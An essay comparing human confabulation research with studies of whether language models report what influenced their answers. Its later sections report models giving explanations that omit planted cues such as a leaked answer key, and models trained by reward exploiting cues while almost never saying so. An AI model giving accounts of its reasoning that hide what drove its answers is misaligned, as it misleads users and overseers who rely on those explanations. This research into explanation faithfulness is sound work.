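# Human confabulation and choice blindness as a standard for judging whether language models respond to reasons

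## What does it mean to respond to reasons, and why compare models with people?

Reason-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise considerations for or against a belief or an action, and to adjust to them. Philosophers developed the idea mainly to explain when people deserve praise or blame. It now comes up in arguments about large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because some critics hold that these models only appear to respond to reasons. Part of the critics' evidence is that models explain their own answers badly. Psychologists have collected similar evidence about people since at least the 1970s.

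A manager hires the candidate whose file is on top of the pile. When a colleague asks why, she says that this candidate had the most relevant experience, and she believes it. But if someone had shuffled the pile that morning, she would have hired whoever ended up on top and cited that person's experience instead.

### What the manager's reason was

"Her reason" could mean several things here. A normative reason is a consideration that really counts in favour of a belief or action. Relevant experience is a normative reason to hire someone, but a file's place in a pile is not. A motivating reason is the consideration that actually moved the agent, which may or may not be a good one. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), a finance minister may introduce a sugar tax because it will reduce child obesity, which is also a good reason to introduce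 it. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it helps her husband's drinks company. A stated reason is whatever the agent offers when someone asks why.

The pile fits none of these. It explains the choice, but it did not motivate the manager in the philosophers' sense, because she never thought of it as a point in the candidate's favour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts facts of this sort in a separate category, explanatory reasons. She may have been motivated only by the thought that this candidate would do. She was not motivated by a comparison of experience, since she would have said the same about anyone.

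Her answer is an example of confabulation, a sincere but ill-grounded account of one's own choice or attitude, given without knowing that it is ill-grounded. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a similar case in which a company director prefers Tim to Arya and cites his confidence and experience. Arya matched him on both, and implicit bias drove the decision. Some definitions require a confabulated claim to be false, but Bortolotti prefers "ill-grounded" because a person with no access to the relevant evidence can still say something true by accident. The manager's candidate may really have had the most experience, but her explanation would still be ill-grounded because his or her experience was not the reason for the choice.

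Bortolotti points out that the manager could also give the same answer without confabulating. The file may have looked richer to her because it lay on top, and she may have chosen the candidate based on that impression. In that case she reports her reason correctly but is wrong about the candidate. Or she may have taken "why did you hire her?" as a request to justify the decision rather than to describe her own thinking. An experimenter who records only the answer cannot tell either case from confabulation, and this problem affects much of the evidence on people.

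### Fischer and Ravizza's account

Whether the manager's choice responded to reasons is a separate question from whether she described it well. The most influential account of responding to reasons comes from Fischer and Ravizza (1998), in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their book *Responsibility and Control*. They divide the capacity into receptivity, which is recognising the reasons there are, and reactivity, which is choosing and acting on the reasons one has recognised. They ask how much of each a person needs to be responsible for an act.

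Strong reasons-responsiveness requires that whenever there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent sees it, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. This is too strict a test of moral responsibility. In *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility*, Nathan Stout describes a weak-willed shoplifter who knows that stealing is wrong and steals anyway. He fails the test but is plainly to blame. The weak version is too lenient, because it requires only one possible scenario in which the agent sees a sufficient reason to do otherwise and acts on it. Stout's second shoplifter would hold back only if a teenager in the café next door happened to be reading a certain novel. He passes the weak test, but nobody would say that he grasps the reasons against theft.

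Fischer and Ravizza settle on a moderate grade, which is stricter about recognising reasons than about acting on them. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the conditions exactly:

- *Regular receptivity.* There are possible scenarios in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the same kind of process is at work, and the agent recognises the reason. These scenarios form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
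- *Weak reactivity.* In at least one such scenario the agent does otherwise, for that reason.

A person who responds to reasons should recognize them in a consistent pattern. Someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket should see that a price of $5 million would be a reason not to buy. If he sees that but doesn't see that $6 million is also too much, his judgments are inconsistent, and counting his correct answers would not reveal the problem. To check for a pattern, Fischer and Ravizza imagine an interviewer who asks the agent about real and hypothetical cases and looks for answers that make sense given the agent's own values and beliefs. Researchers actually conduct interviews much like this with language models.

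Fischer and Ravizza set a lower bar for reactivity because they think it is "all of a piece", so a process that can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. Many commentators doubt this. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, keep the threshold and add degrees above it. In their example, Marcia, who is depressed, fails to collect a friend from the airport, and Thomas fails to because a favourite film is on. Both would have left home for a million dollars or because of a fire, so both meet the threshold. But circumstances would have had to change much more for Marcia to react to a reason to leave, so she is less to blame. If responsiveness comes in degrees, we can compare how responsive people and models are, not only whether they are responsive.

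The test applies to the mechanism, the process that led to the act, not to the person as a whole. If a thoughtful person acts because of a seizure, her general good sense does not make that act responsive to reasons, because no reason could have affected the seizure. To apply the test, we therefore hold the actual process fixed and ask what it would have produced if the reasons had been different. Fischer (2006) explains in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* that these hypothetical cases do not have to show that the agent could really have done otherwise. They describe a disposition of the process that did run, much as "it would shatter if it fell" describes a glass that stays on the shelf.

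Suppose the manager skimmed the top file and would have hired that candidate unless something looked wrong. A forged degree in that file would have stopped her, but a far stronger candidate three files down would have made no difference. Her process responds to some reasons but misses the comparative ones, which make up most of a hiring decision. Fischer and Ravizza leave it to judgement how regular such responses must be. Todd and Tognazzini challenge this with the example of Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except one victim's as a reason not to slap them. Tony easily passes both conditions, yet it seems unfair to blame him for slapping that victim, since he could not recognise the victim's pain as a reason not to. Their most promising repair is to require that the agent be able to recognise the reason actually present. The objection looks sound, and it also applies to tests of models,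 because a model with a good average record may still miss the reason present in a particular case.

A rival view starts from rationality instead of responsibility, and counts only the reasons a person has access to. Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, discusses the standard case. Bernard orders a gin and tonic, but the glass in front of him contains petrol that looks and smells like one. The petrol is an excellent reason not to drink, but Bernard has no way of knowing about it, so he is not irrational if he drinks. If he happened to leave the glass alone, he would act in accordance with that reason without responding to it, because the petrol would not help explain what he did. Safaei thinks the access view still fails. Someone may be competent to act on a reason without being competent to work out that she has it, and the view then excuses a person who believes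 she ought to do something but does not intend to do it.

We don't need to settle that dispute here, because the two approaches serve different purposes. An adviser wants to know what someone should have done given all the facts. Whether to criticise that person depends partly on what she should have done given the facts available to her. A fair test of responsiveness to reasons should take the second approach. It should not penalise a manager for overlooking information that was missing from the file, or a model for overlooking a fact that neither its instructions nor its training supplied.

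### Three capacities, and a measure for one of them

The manager's story involves three abilities that experiments can separate. The first is sensitivity, which means changing one's judgement when something relevant changes and keeping it when something irrelevant does. The second is accurate self-report, which means correctly stating what influenced one's judgement. A chess player can have the first without the second if she finds excellent moves but explains very badly how she found them. The third is recognising one's own choices. If an assistant mixed up the files and the next day handed the manager a rejected candidate's papers as those of the person she hired, she might object, or she might start explaining what she liked about the rejected candidate. Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions concern sensitivity, and neither mentions self-report.

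Sensitivity has a simple measure. Let *R* be the share of judgements that change after a relevant change, and *I* the share that change after an irrelevant one. Then

sensitivity = *R* − *I*

which runs from −1 to 1. As an invented example, four judges each accept 100 applications. They then look at the same applications again with one fact altered so that acceptance is no longer right (a required licence turns out to be forged), and once more in the original version with only the file's place in the pile altered.

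| Judge | Changed after forged licence | Changed after new place in pile | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful manager | 80% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Impressionable manager | 95% | 60% | 0.35 |
| Manager who never changes her mind | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The impressionable manager catches the most forgeries but scores half as much as the careful one. The subtraction also removes credit for randomness, which is useful with language models because they can give different answers to the same question on different runs.

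A model that responds to reasons must both ignore irrelevant changes and respond to relevant ones. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) treats steadiness under irrelevant changes as evidence that a model is tracking what matters morally. Across eight models, padding such as emotional distractors often altered how many morally relevant features a model listed, but generally not the moral content of the list. This steadiness is evidence, but a judge who never changes her mind would look just as steady, so we also need evidence that the model's judgments change when the relevant facts do.

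The measure has weaknesses. Someone must decide beforehand which changes are relevant, and in moral cases people disagree about that. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares models with human respondents and finds that models' judgments often shift a good deal in settled cases where people's hardly change. Using people as the standard is convenient, but it builds any human failing into the test. The score is also an average, so Tony would do very well on it, as would the concert-goer with the strange view of $6 million tickets. Evaluators therefore need to look at the pattern of answers as well as the total.

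### How a language model answers and explains

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes how the model computes the probability of each possible next token given the text so far, adds one, and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers first train the model to predict enormous amounts of text, then train it further on example conversations and human rankings of its replies. The context is all the text the model can use when it produces its next words, including its own earlier replies. Many recent models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text that comes before the answer and becomes part of its context. When a user asks the model to explain an answer, the question joins the context, which includes that answer, and the model generates the explanation token by token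 rather than printing out a record of the computation that produced the answer.

Two papers differ on how serious a problem it is if a model's explanation doesn't describe what caused its answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) plays down the problem, arguing that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want considerations that would make the answer make sense, and that human explanations seem to have the same structure. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) is more critical, and suggests that model output may contain a "structural analog" of confabulation, meaning plausible explanations with no connection to the actual causes. Applied to models, "confabulation" describes the output and doesn't assume that the model is sincere.

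Some philosophers think that this machinery rules out responding to reasons. Keshet (2026) argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* that reasons do not guide a model's outputs, and that a chain of thought does not help, because picking the most likely or most consistent continuation is not weighing reasons as reasons. Such arguments often infer that a model only predicts tokens from the fact that developers trained it to predict them. Millière and Buckner call this inference the redescription fallacy. What a trained model can do is partly an empirical question, which they want to answer with controlled experiments and studies of its internal workings. This objection does not refute Keshet's argument, which also rests on the claim that nothing a model produces has meaning for the model itself, and no behavioural test will settle that claim. But Keshet is arguing about moral responsibility,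 and researchers can study whether a system picks up relevant considerations and adjusts to them without first deciding whether anyone could blame it.

More often, critics object to how models perform. *Black Box Deployed* (2025), for instance, argues that models often construct their explanations after the decision, and that anyone who mistakes these for the actual reasoning credits models with understanding they lack. But people also give wrong explanations of their choices after the fact, defend choices they did not make, and change their verdicts when only the wording changes. Hardly anyone concludes from this that people do not respond to reasons. So either these failings undermine agency less than critics of models suppose, or something other than the failings must justify treating models differently. The parity argument disputes that there is such a justification.

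## How accurately do people report why they chose?

The manager who hired whoever was on top of the pile is invented, but psychologists have run many similar experiments. They change something about a choice, such as the order of the options, measure whether people choose differently, and then ask them why they made their choice. People are poor at reporting the influence of order or position, but much better at reporting how much they cared about a feature such as the size of a house.

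### Four identical pairs of stockings

Nisbett and Wilson describe the best-known experiment in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). Posing as consumer researchers in a store, they showed 52 passers-by a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked which pair was the best quality. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, gives the percentage who chose each pair, taken from a fuller account that Wilson and Nisbett published in 1978. The head counts can be calculated from those percentages.

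| Position in the row | Share who chose it | People out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Leftmost | 12% | 6 |
| Second | 17% | 9 |
| Third | 31% | 16 |
| Rightmost | 40% | 21 |

If position had made no difference, about 13 people would have picked each pair. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected it, almost everyone said no, usually with a worried glance, as if they thought they had misunderstood the question or the interviewer was mad.

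Nisbett and Wilson found this effect by accident, after failing to sway people with the garments' smell. When 378 people judged a display of four different nightgowns, they also favoured the right-hand side. Later results are mixed. According to Nakajima and colleagues, one team found the effect with athletic socks only when shoppers were short of time, and shoppers in a Californian study preferred the middle of the shelf. The hand people use may also matter. In an earlier experiment in a mock shop, Nakajima and others put a blood-pressure cuff on one of each person's arms so that they would reach with a particular hand without thinking about it. People who used the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those who used the left hand took 63% from the leftmost.

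### Explaining oneself from shared beliefs

Nisbett and Wilson think that people who explain a choice seldom consult a memory of how they made it. Instead they judge which causes are plausible, using beliefs shared within their culture. They might find it plausible that they preferred a stocking for its knit, but not for its place on a table. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there may simply have asked herself why people enjoy parties, then checked that nobody she strongly disliked was there. Her explanation may well be right, but on this theory she did not reach it by introspection.

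If the theory is correct, an outsider who has only a short description of the situation should explain a choice as well as the person who made it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a job application. Women read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis-centre counsellor. The experimenters varied five factors: whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic results, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each factor had affected each rating. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would affect their own judgement of an applicant.

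The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Rating | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

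The readers correctly identified what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so did the outsiders, whose guesses correlated 0.98 with the real effects. For the other three ratings, both groups made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that an accurate report is evidence of self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because each compares averages for only five factors, so one unusual factor could change it greatly. An average also does not show how well any individual reader knew what had influenced her. Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, reanalysed the same data and found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They also thought that Nisbett and his associates had used the wrong statistical tests in several studies.

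The 1977 paper doesn't establish an everyday error rate either, because Nisbett and Wilson, by their own account, mostly picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They also acknowledged that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### A split-brain patient explains a shovel

In the stockings experiment, the experimenters had to infer the real cause from the pattern of choices, but in split-brain research they control it. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves of the brain. Each half receives visual input mainly from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and the left half usually produces speech. Michael Gazzaniga and his colleagues could therefore show each half something different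 and ask patients to explain their own actions.

*Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* describes their most famous trial:

1. The patient's left hemisphere saw a chicken claw, and his right hemisphere saw a snow scene.
2. He pointed to cards that went with what he had seen. His right hand chose a chicken, to match the claw, and his left hand chose a shovel, to match the snow.
3. The experimenter asked why he had picked those two cards. The hemisphere that had to answer knew about the claw but had no information about the snow.

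The patient answered that the reason was simple. The claw went with the chicken, and, as *Creative brains* also recounts, the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken coop. His explanation for the chicken was correct, but he confabulated the one for the shovel. He gave both with the same ease, though he could have said that he did not know why he had picked the shovel. Gazzaniga proposed that the left hemisphere contains an "interpreter", a system that makes sense of whatever information reaches it, even when there are gaps.

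The trial shows that a person can give a fluent reason for an action without any access to its cause, and not notice the lack. It can't show how often this happens to people with intact brains, because the surgery removed that access. *The Lack of Self-Consciousness in Right Brain-Damaged Patients* points out that in healthy people the information passes from the right hemisphere to the left, so the speaking hemisphere would have received the information about the snow. The separation may not be complete even after surgery. *Visual integration across fixation* reports growing evidence that split-brain patients can say whether and where something appeared anywhere in their visual field. That is much less than recognising a snow scene, but it means the speaking hemisphere sometimes has more information than the classic account assumes.

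Confabulation is also harder to detect in people with intact brains. In *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) observe that patients' confabulations are easy to spot because they clash with obvious facts. A healthy shopper's explanation sounds sensible whether it is right or wrong, and researchers have no set of explanations known to be genuine to compare it with. Johansson and colleagues addressed this problem with choice blindness, in which people explain a choice they did not make.

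### How many of the shoppers were wrong?

Smith and Miller criticize Nisbett and Wilson for, among other things, defining causes in a way that makes them inaccessible to participants. In the stocking study, an experimenter detects the influence of position by comparing many people's choices, but each shopper has only her own choice to go on. A position effect across the group does not show that any particular shopper misreported.

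The arithmetic makes the point clearer. Suppose 100 people choose among four identical pairs and 40 take the last one. Chance alone would have given it 25. Position therefore need have decided the choice for only about 15 of the 40, and the other 25 may be telling the truth when they deny that it did. In general, if a share *p* of people choose an option and a share *c* would have chosen it without the influence, the smallest fraction of those choosers whose choice the influence decided is

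(*p* − *c*) / *p*

which here is 15/40, or 37.5%. In Nisbett and Wilson's own sample it comes to about 8 of the 21 people who took the rightmost pair.

This calculation assumes that if position had no effect, a quarter of the people would still have picked the last pair. Because the stockings were identical, their reasons could only have been incidental, such as the way the light fell on them. The calculation also assumes that position drew people towards the last pair and pushed nobody away from it. If some people avoid the end of a row, position must have decided the choice for more than 15 people to produce the same total.

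Even if 15 is the right number, the other 25 may have answered incorrectly. Position might have determined the choices of 15 people and had no effect on anyone else, or it might have slightly influenced all 100, raising each person's chance of taking the last pair from 25% to 40%. The totals would be the same, so we can't tell from the stocking data which happened. But the interviewer asked whether position had *any* effect, so if it influenced everyone slightly, everyone who said no was wrong.

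The objection limits how many people misreported, but it does not show that everyone reported accurately. Virtually everyone denied that position had influenced them, so if it decided the choice for even eight shoppers, nearly all of those eight were mistaken. Nisbett and Wilson concede that the influences they studied may often have been necessary but not sufficient for a response, so people could be right to name something else as more important. In another experiment, they estimated how many people a cue had influenced. Students who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share who gave the expected word rose from 10% to 20%, so about half of the students who gave it would have done so without the cue. Depending on the word, the number of students who reported an influence ranged from none to well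 over twice the number whom the cue could have influenced.

When few people would have given a response unprompted, a group result is strong evidence of what influenced each person who gave it. In an experiment Maier published in 1931, people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Most could not find the hardest solution, which was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. After they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord moving, and they typically solved the problem within 45 seconds. Here *c* is close to zero, so the hint caused almost all of these solutions. Yet fewer than a third of people mentioned it, even under persistent questioning. Some had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them said that the useless hint had helped and that the real one had not.

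A different criticism is that the shoppers were right about their reasons even though their choices depended on position. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, point out that people may have examined the stockings one by one from left to right. If the later pairs then seemed better to a shopper, and she took the last one for that reason, she was correct to give it as her motivating reason. She is in the same position as a manager who thought the top file looked richer. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) similarly argues that the experiment tests whether people know what caused a mental process, whereas introspection, if it works, reveals the process itself.

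This defence has some merit, but nobody checked whether the shoppers formed such impressions before choosing or made them up when the interviewer asked. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the influence of position only to avoid looking silly. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) makes a similar criticism of their data as a whole, that participants may have been responding to what they thought the experimenter expected.

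### How well people know their own priorities

People choosing between identical stockings have no good reason to prefer one over another. Real options usually differ in several ways, so people have given each feature some weight that they could try to report. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested whether people can report these weights accurately. After exclusions, their five studies had 1,144 participants from US samples nationally representative for age, race and gender. Of these, 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how someone else had chosen.

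Each participant made 100 choices, either between two rental homes or between two films. A table described both options by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants who chose between films had to watch the trailer of one they had picked later on. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing but did not warn them that they would have to describe it. Afterwards, participants rated how much each feature had mattered.

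Morris and colleagues then estimated from the choices how much each feature really had mattered. In the textbook model, the value of an option is a weighted sum,

value = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₉*x*₉

where each *x* is how the option scores on a feature and each *w* is the weight the person gives that feature. Many people take shortcuts instead. They may decide on a single feature, or count every feature they care about equally. Only 40% of the choosers followed the full textbook method. Older studies had assumed that everyone did, which probably distorted their estimates of how well people know themselves. Morris and colleagues fitted each person's choices with several models, including the shortcuts, and compared the resulting weights with the ones the person reported.

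The correlation between reported and estimated weights averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of those choosing homes used a single feature, and they could score almost perfectly just by naming it. Without people who used a single feature, the averages were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. People described the method they had used less accurately. Between 35% and 47% identified every part of it correctly, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

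The study also included the comparison with outsiders that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. Observers saw all of another person's choices and earned a bonus for estimating that person's weights accurately. The choosers had no such bonus but were still more accurate, with correlations that were higher by 0.17 on average for homes and 0.25 for films. The observers' correlations were roughly 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so observers could learn much of what the choosers knew about their own weights for homes by watching them choose.

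Morris and colleagues suggest that introspection supplied the rest, though they cannot rule out other private knowledge, such as memories of past preferences. Peter White warned in 1987, in a passage that Johansson and colleagues quote, that an accurate report is not straightforward evidence of introspective access. This matters less here than it does for a theory of introspection, because a stated reason can be correct however the person arrived at it.

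Experts had expected people's reports to be much less accurate. When Morris and colleagues described the homes study to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, which only three of them made.

A study of food choices found low accuracy, but this probably reflects poor measurement as well as poor self-knowledge. Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine features. Only 12.9% correctly named the feature that influenced them most, compared with the 11% expected from random guessing. Twenty-seven choices are few for estimating how much each of nine features matters. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that accurate estimates need a large number. When two features matter almost equally, a small error is enough to rank the wrong one first.

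Individual accuracy in Morris and colleagues' studies ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the traits they measured, including how self-reflective people rated themselves, reliably predicted who would do well. The task was also artificial because it presented homes as a table of nine labelled features, and labels may make it easier for people to notice what they are weighing. Even so, the test is precise enough that researchers have given language models a similar one.

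### When people's reports can be trusted

These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Morris and colleagues asked about features that anyone could see and would accept as reasons. They shuffled the order of the options, so they did not test whether people could report an effect of position. A person could know exactly how much she cared about kitchens without knowing that she tended to choose the home on the right.

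Nisbett and Wilson themselves expected people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and plausible, and few other causes are plausible. If a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him. Training also helps. In older studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, the weights they said they gave to different factors differed seriously from the weights they used, but the two almost always corresponded to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson attributed this correspondence to the rules that both professions teach explicitly. A manager who has learned to check for a licence will probably be right when she says that a missing licence put her off.

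People report least reliably on what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgement, such as the order in which options appear or how an option contrasts with the one before it. They also tend to miss small causes of large effects and things that did not happen, such as a colleague's failure to say hello. Insomniacs in one study blamed stress or anxiety and overlooked overheated bedrooms and irregular hours. Reports become less reliable after a delay, because people forget the real cause and give a stock explanation instead.

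Nisbett and Wilson add that some of these influences may persist only because people are unaware of them. A shopper who realised she was favouring the right-hand side would presumably try to correct for it.

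## How accurately do language models report what moved their answers?

Researchers test language models much as Nisbett and Wilson tested shoppers, by adding something that should make no difference and checking whether the model's explanation mentions it. Models often leave it out, though how often depends on the model, what the researchers added and what they count as a mention. Like people, models report more accurately when asked how much weight they gave to a list of features.

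### The planted-cue test

Most of these experiments use multiple-choice questions and a planted cue, which is a piece of text or formatting that points to a wrong answer. The test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without the cue and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with the cue added, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the answer the cue pointed to.
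4. Count how many of the explanations in those cases mention the cue.

The result is

acknowledgement rate = (changed answers whose explanation mentions the cue) / (all changed answers)

Suppose a researcher asks a model 500 questions, and the professor's supposed opinion changes 100 of its answers to the option the professor favours. If the model mentions the professor when explaining 30 of those 100 answers, its acknowledgement rate is 30%. The rate excludes the other 400 answers, so it does not measure how easily the cue misleads the model. A second model that switched to the professor's option only twice and mentioned him once would score 50%, although it is much harder to mislead.

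Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's summary in *Lie to Me* (2026), some cues were patterns in the position of the answers, and others attributed an answer to an authority. Both kinds shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' explanations did not mention the cues.

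The stocking shoppers explained their choices afterward, when an interviewer asked. In most model studies, the explanation is the chain of thought, which is closer to thinking aloud than to an interview because the model writes it before answering and without being asked what influenced it.

### Asking one question a hundred times

Nobody could tell which shoppers position had influenced, because each of them chose only once. A model, however, retains nothing from an earlier run unless someone puts it in the context, so researchers can ask it the same question many times with the cue and many times without. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies explanations that models give after answering, measures the effect of a cue as

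effect = P(answer = X | cue) − P(answer = X | no cue)

where X is the answer the cue points to. The subtraction is necessary because models tend to favour options near the top of the list and would sometimes choose X anyway.

In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) expose an influence on a single decision by repeating the same question. They asked GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, which of two candidates was better qualified to be a nurse. One was a 54-year-old man, intelligent and compassionate, and the other a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and solved problems well. The model chose the younger candidate in 74 of 100 runs. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it chose the younger candidate 30% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character in both versions and never mentioned gender.

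No one could run this experiment on a single hiring manager, because she would remember the first file when she saw the second. Researchers could give the two versions to different managers, but that would measure an average effect without showing which managers gender had swayed. Smith and Miller raised this difficulty. Even with a model, a hundred runs show how strongly gender affects the answers to this question, but not whether it decided the answer in any particular run.

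Matton and colleagues extend the idea to whole sets of questions. They use a second language model to rewrite each question, changing one feature at a time, and compare how much each feature shifts the answers with how often the explanations cite it as an influence. Most planted-cue studies are cruder, typically running each question once with the cue and once without, so a few of the changes they count may come from adding any text at all.

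### How often models mention the cue

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the answers that the cue had changed, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Explanations that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it. When training by reward led models to exploit such cues more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

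Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions. Five kinds of written cue changed 10,276 answers in total. Young assessed the explanations in two ways. In the first, another language model judged whether each explanation depended on the cue to reach its answer. In the second, a program searched for telltale words such as "professor", and a panel of three models judged the explanations that contained none.

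| What the cue told the model | One judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question give this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
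| All five | 69.7% | 82.6% |

In the professor's row, the result depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. An explanation can name the professor and then argue for his answer on other grounds, as though his opinion had made no difference. The word search counts this as an acknowledgement, but the judge may not. The higher figure measures how often explanations mention the cue, while the lower one is closer to a measure of how often they are faithful.

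Individual models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% by the judge's count, and model size was a poor predictor of the rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the new cues were less subtle, the judge was more generous, and the model may have changed since. The earlier figures are therefore poor estimates of how reasoning models behave in general.

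Young also tried a sixth cue, reordering the options so that the wrong answer always came first. This is the nearest equivalent to the row of stockings, but it changed only 186 answers. Young left it out of the comparison because a word search cannot detect it. The high rates in the table are all for cues that the model received as sentences or labels, which are easy to mention.

Users often read the final answer but not the chain of thought. A simpler word count by Young found a reference to the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. Of 10,506 changed answers, there were 55.4% where the model mentioned the cue only in its chain of thought, and 11.8% where it didn't mention the cue at all.

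A model's final answer is the closer match for what a shopper told the interviewer, since nobody could read the shopper's thoughts. Models look worse by that comparison. But the interviewer had asked the shoppers for their reasons, while the models were only asked to answer a question. A model's explanation of why C is correct may therefore be a justification of the answer rather than a report of how the model reached it, as the hiring manager's answer might have been.

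For *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) gave misleading cues to 11 models in December 2025 and found that 20.7% of their explanations mentioned the cue. That figure includes cases in which the cue changed nothing and the model had no influence to report, so it is not an acknowledgement rate. GPT-5.2 mentioned the cue 2.0% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.5 48.5%. When Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed any hints and whether these had influenced them, they confirmed noticing one in 99.4% of cases.

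The cue was still in the context, so a model could find it when the follow-up question indicated what to look for, whether or not it had affected the original answer. Mehta's conclusion that the models had perceived the cue and chosen not to report it therefore doesn't follow. Unlike the models, the shoppers who denied the influence of position had no record to consult.

Telling the models in advance to look for hints raised the reporting rate to 100%, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of questions that contained none. The true false-alarm rate may be lower, because Mehta's search terms include "hint", so a reply that no hint was present could count as reporting one.

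Models sometimes reveal their use of a cue even when they could easily hide it. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) tested 11 models with cues presented as small puzzles and found that they tended to work through the puzzles in writing, even when they could have solved them silently.

### Naming an influence without resisting it

A model can acknowledge misleading cues in most of its explanations and still judge poorly. Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond What They Say*, tested models that take pictures as well as text. One of these, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had correctly named the colour of a shape in 50 pictures. When the researchers added marks to the pictures that endorsed a wrong colour, the model chose that colour 44 times and mentioned the marks in only 4 of those explanations. When they also added a misleading sentence, it made 49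 errors, and 43 of the explanations mentioned at least one of the cues.

The acknowledgement rate rose from 9% to 88%, while the model became slightly easier to mislead. Most of the new acknowledgements were about the sentence, and only 8 of the 49 explanations mentioned the marks, but a single rate for "any cue" would not have shown this difference.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) found a similar separation in the explanations that models give after learning they were wrong. In July 2026, Lee showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked which came from a man of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal and hesitant. In most sessions, Lee then revealed who had written each answer and asked the model what had led it to its choices.

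DeepSeek V4 used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, far more often than any other model. It was also the least accurate when it had no information about where the texts came from, and the most confident. It got 23% of its matches right, compared with the 33% expected from guessing, and its confidence averaged 88%. Claude Fable 5 got 94% right with an average confidence of 67%, and used some form of "stereotype" in 18 of its 96 explanations.

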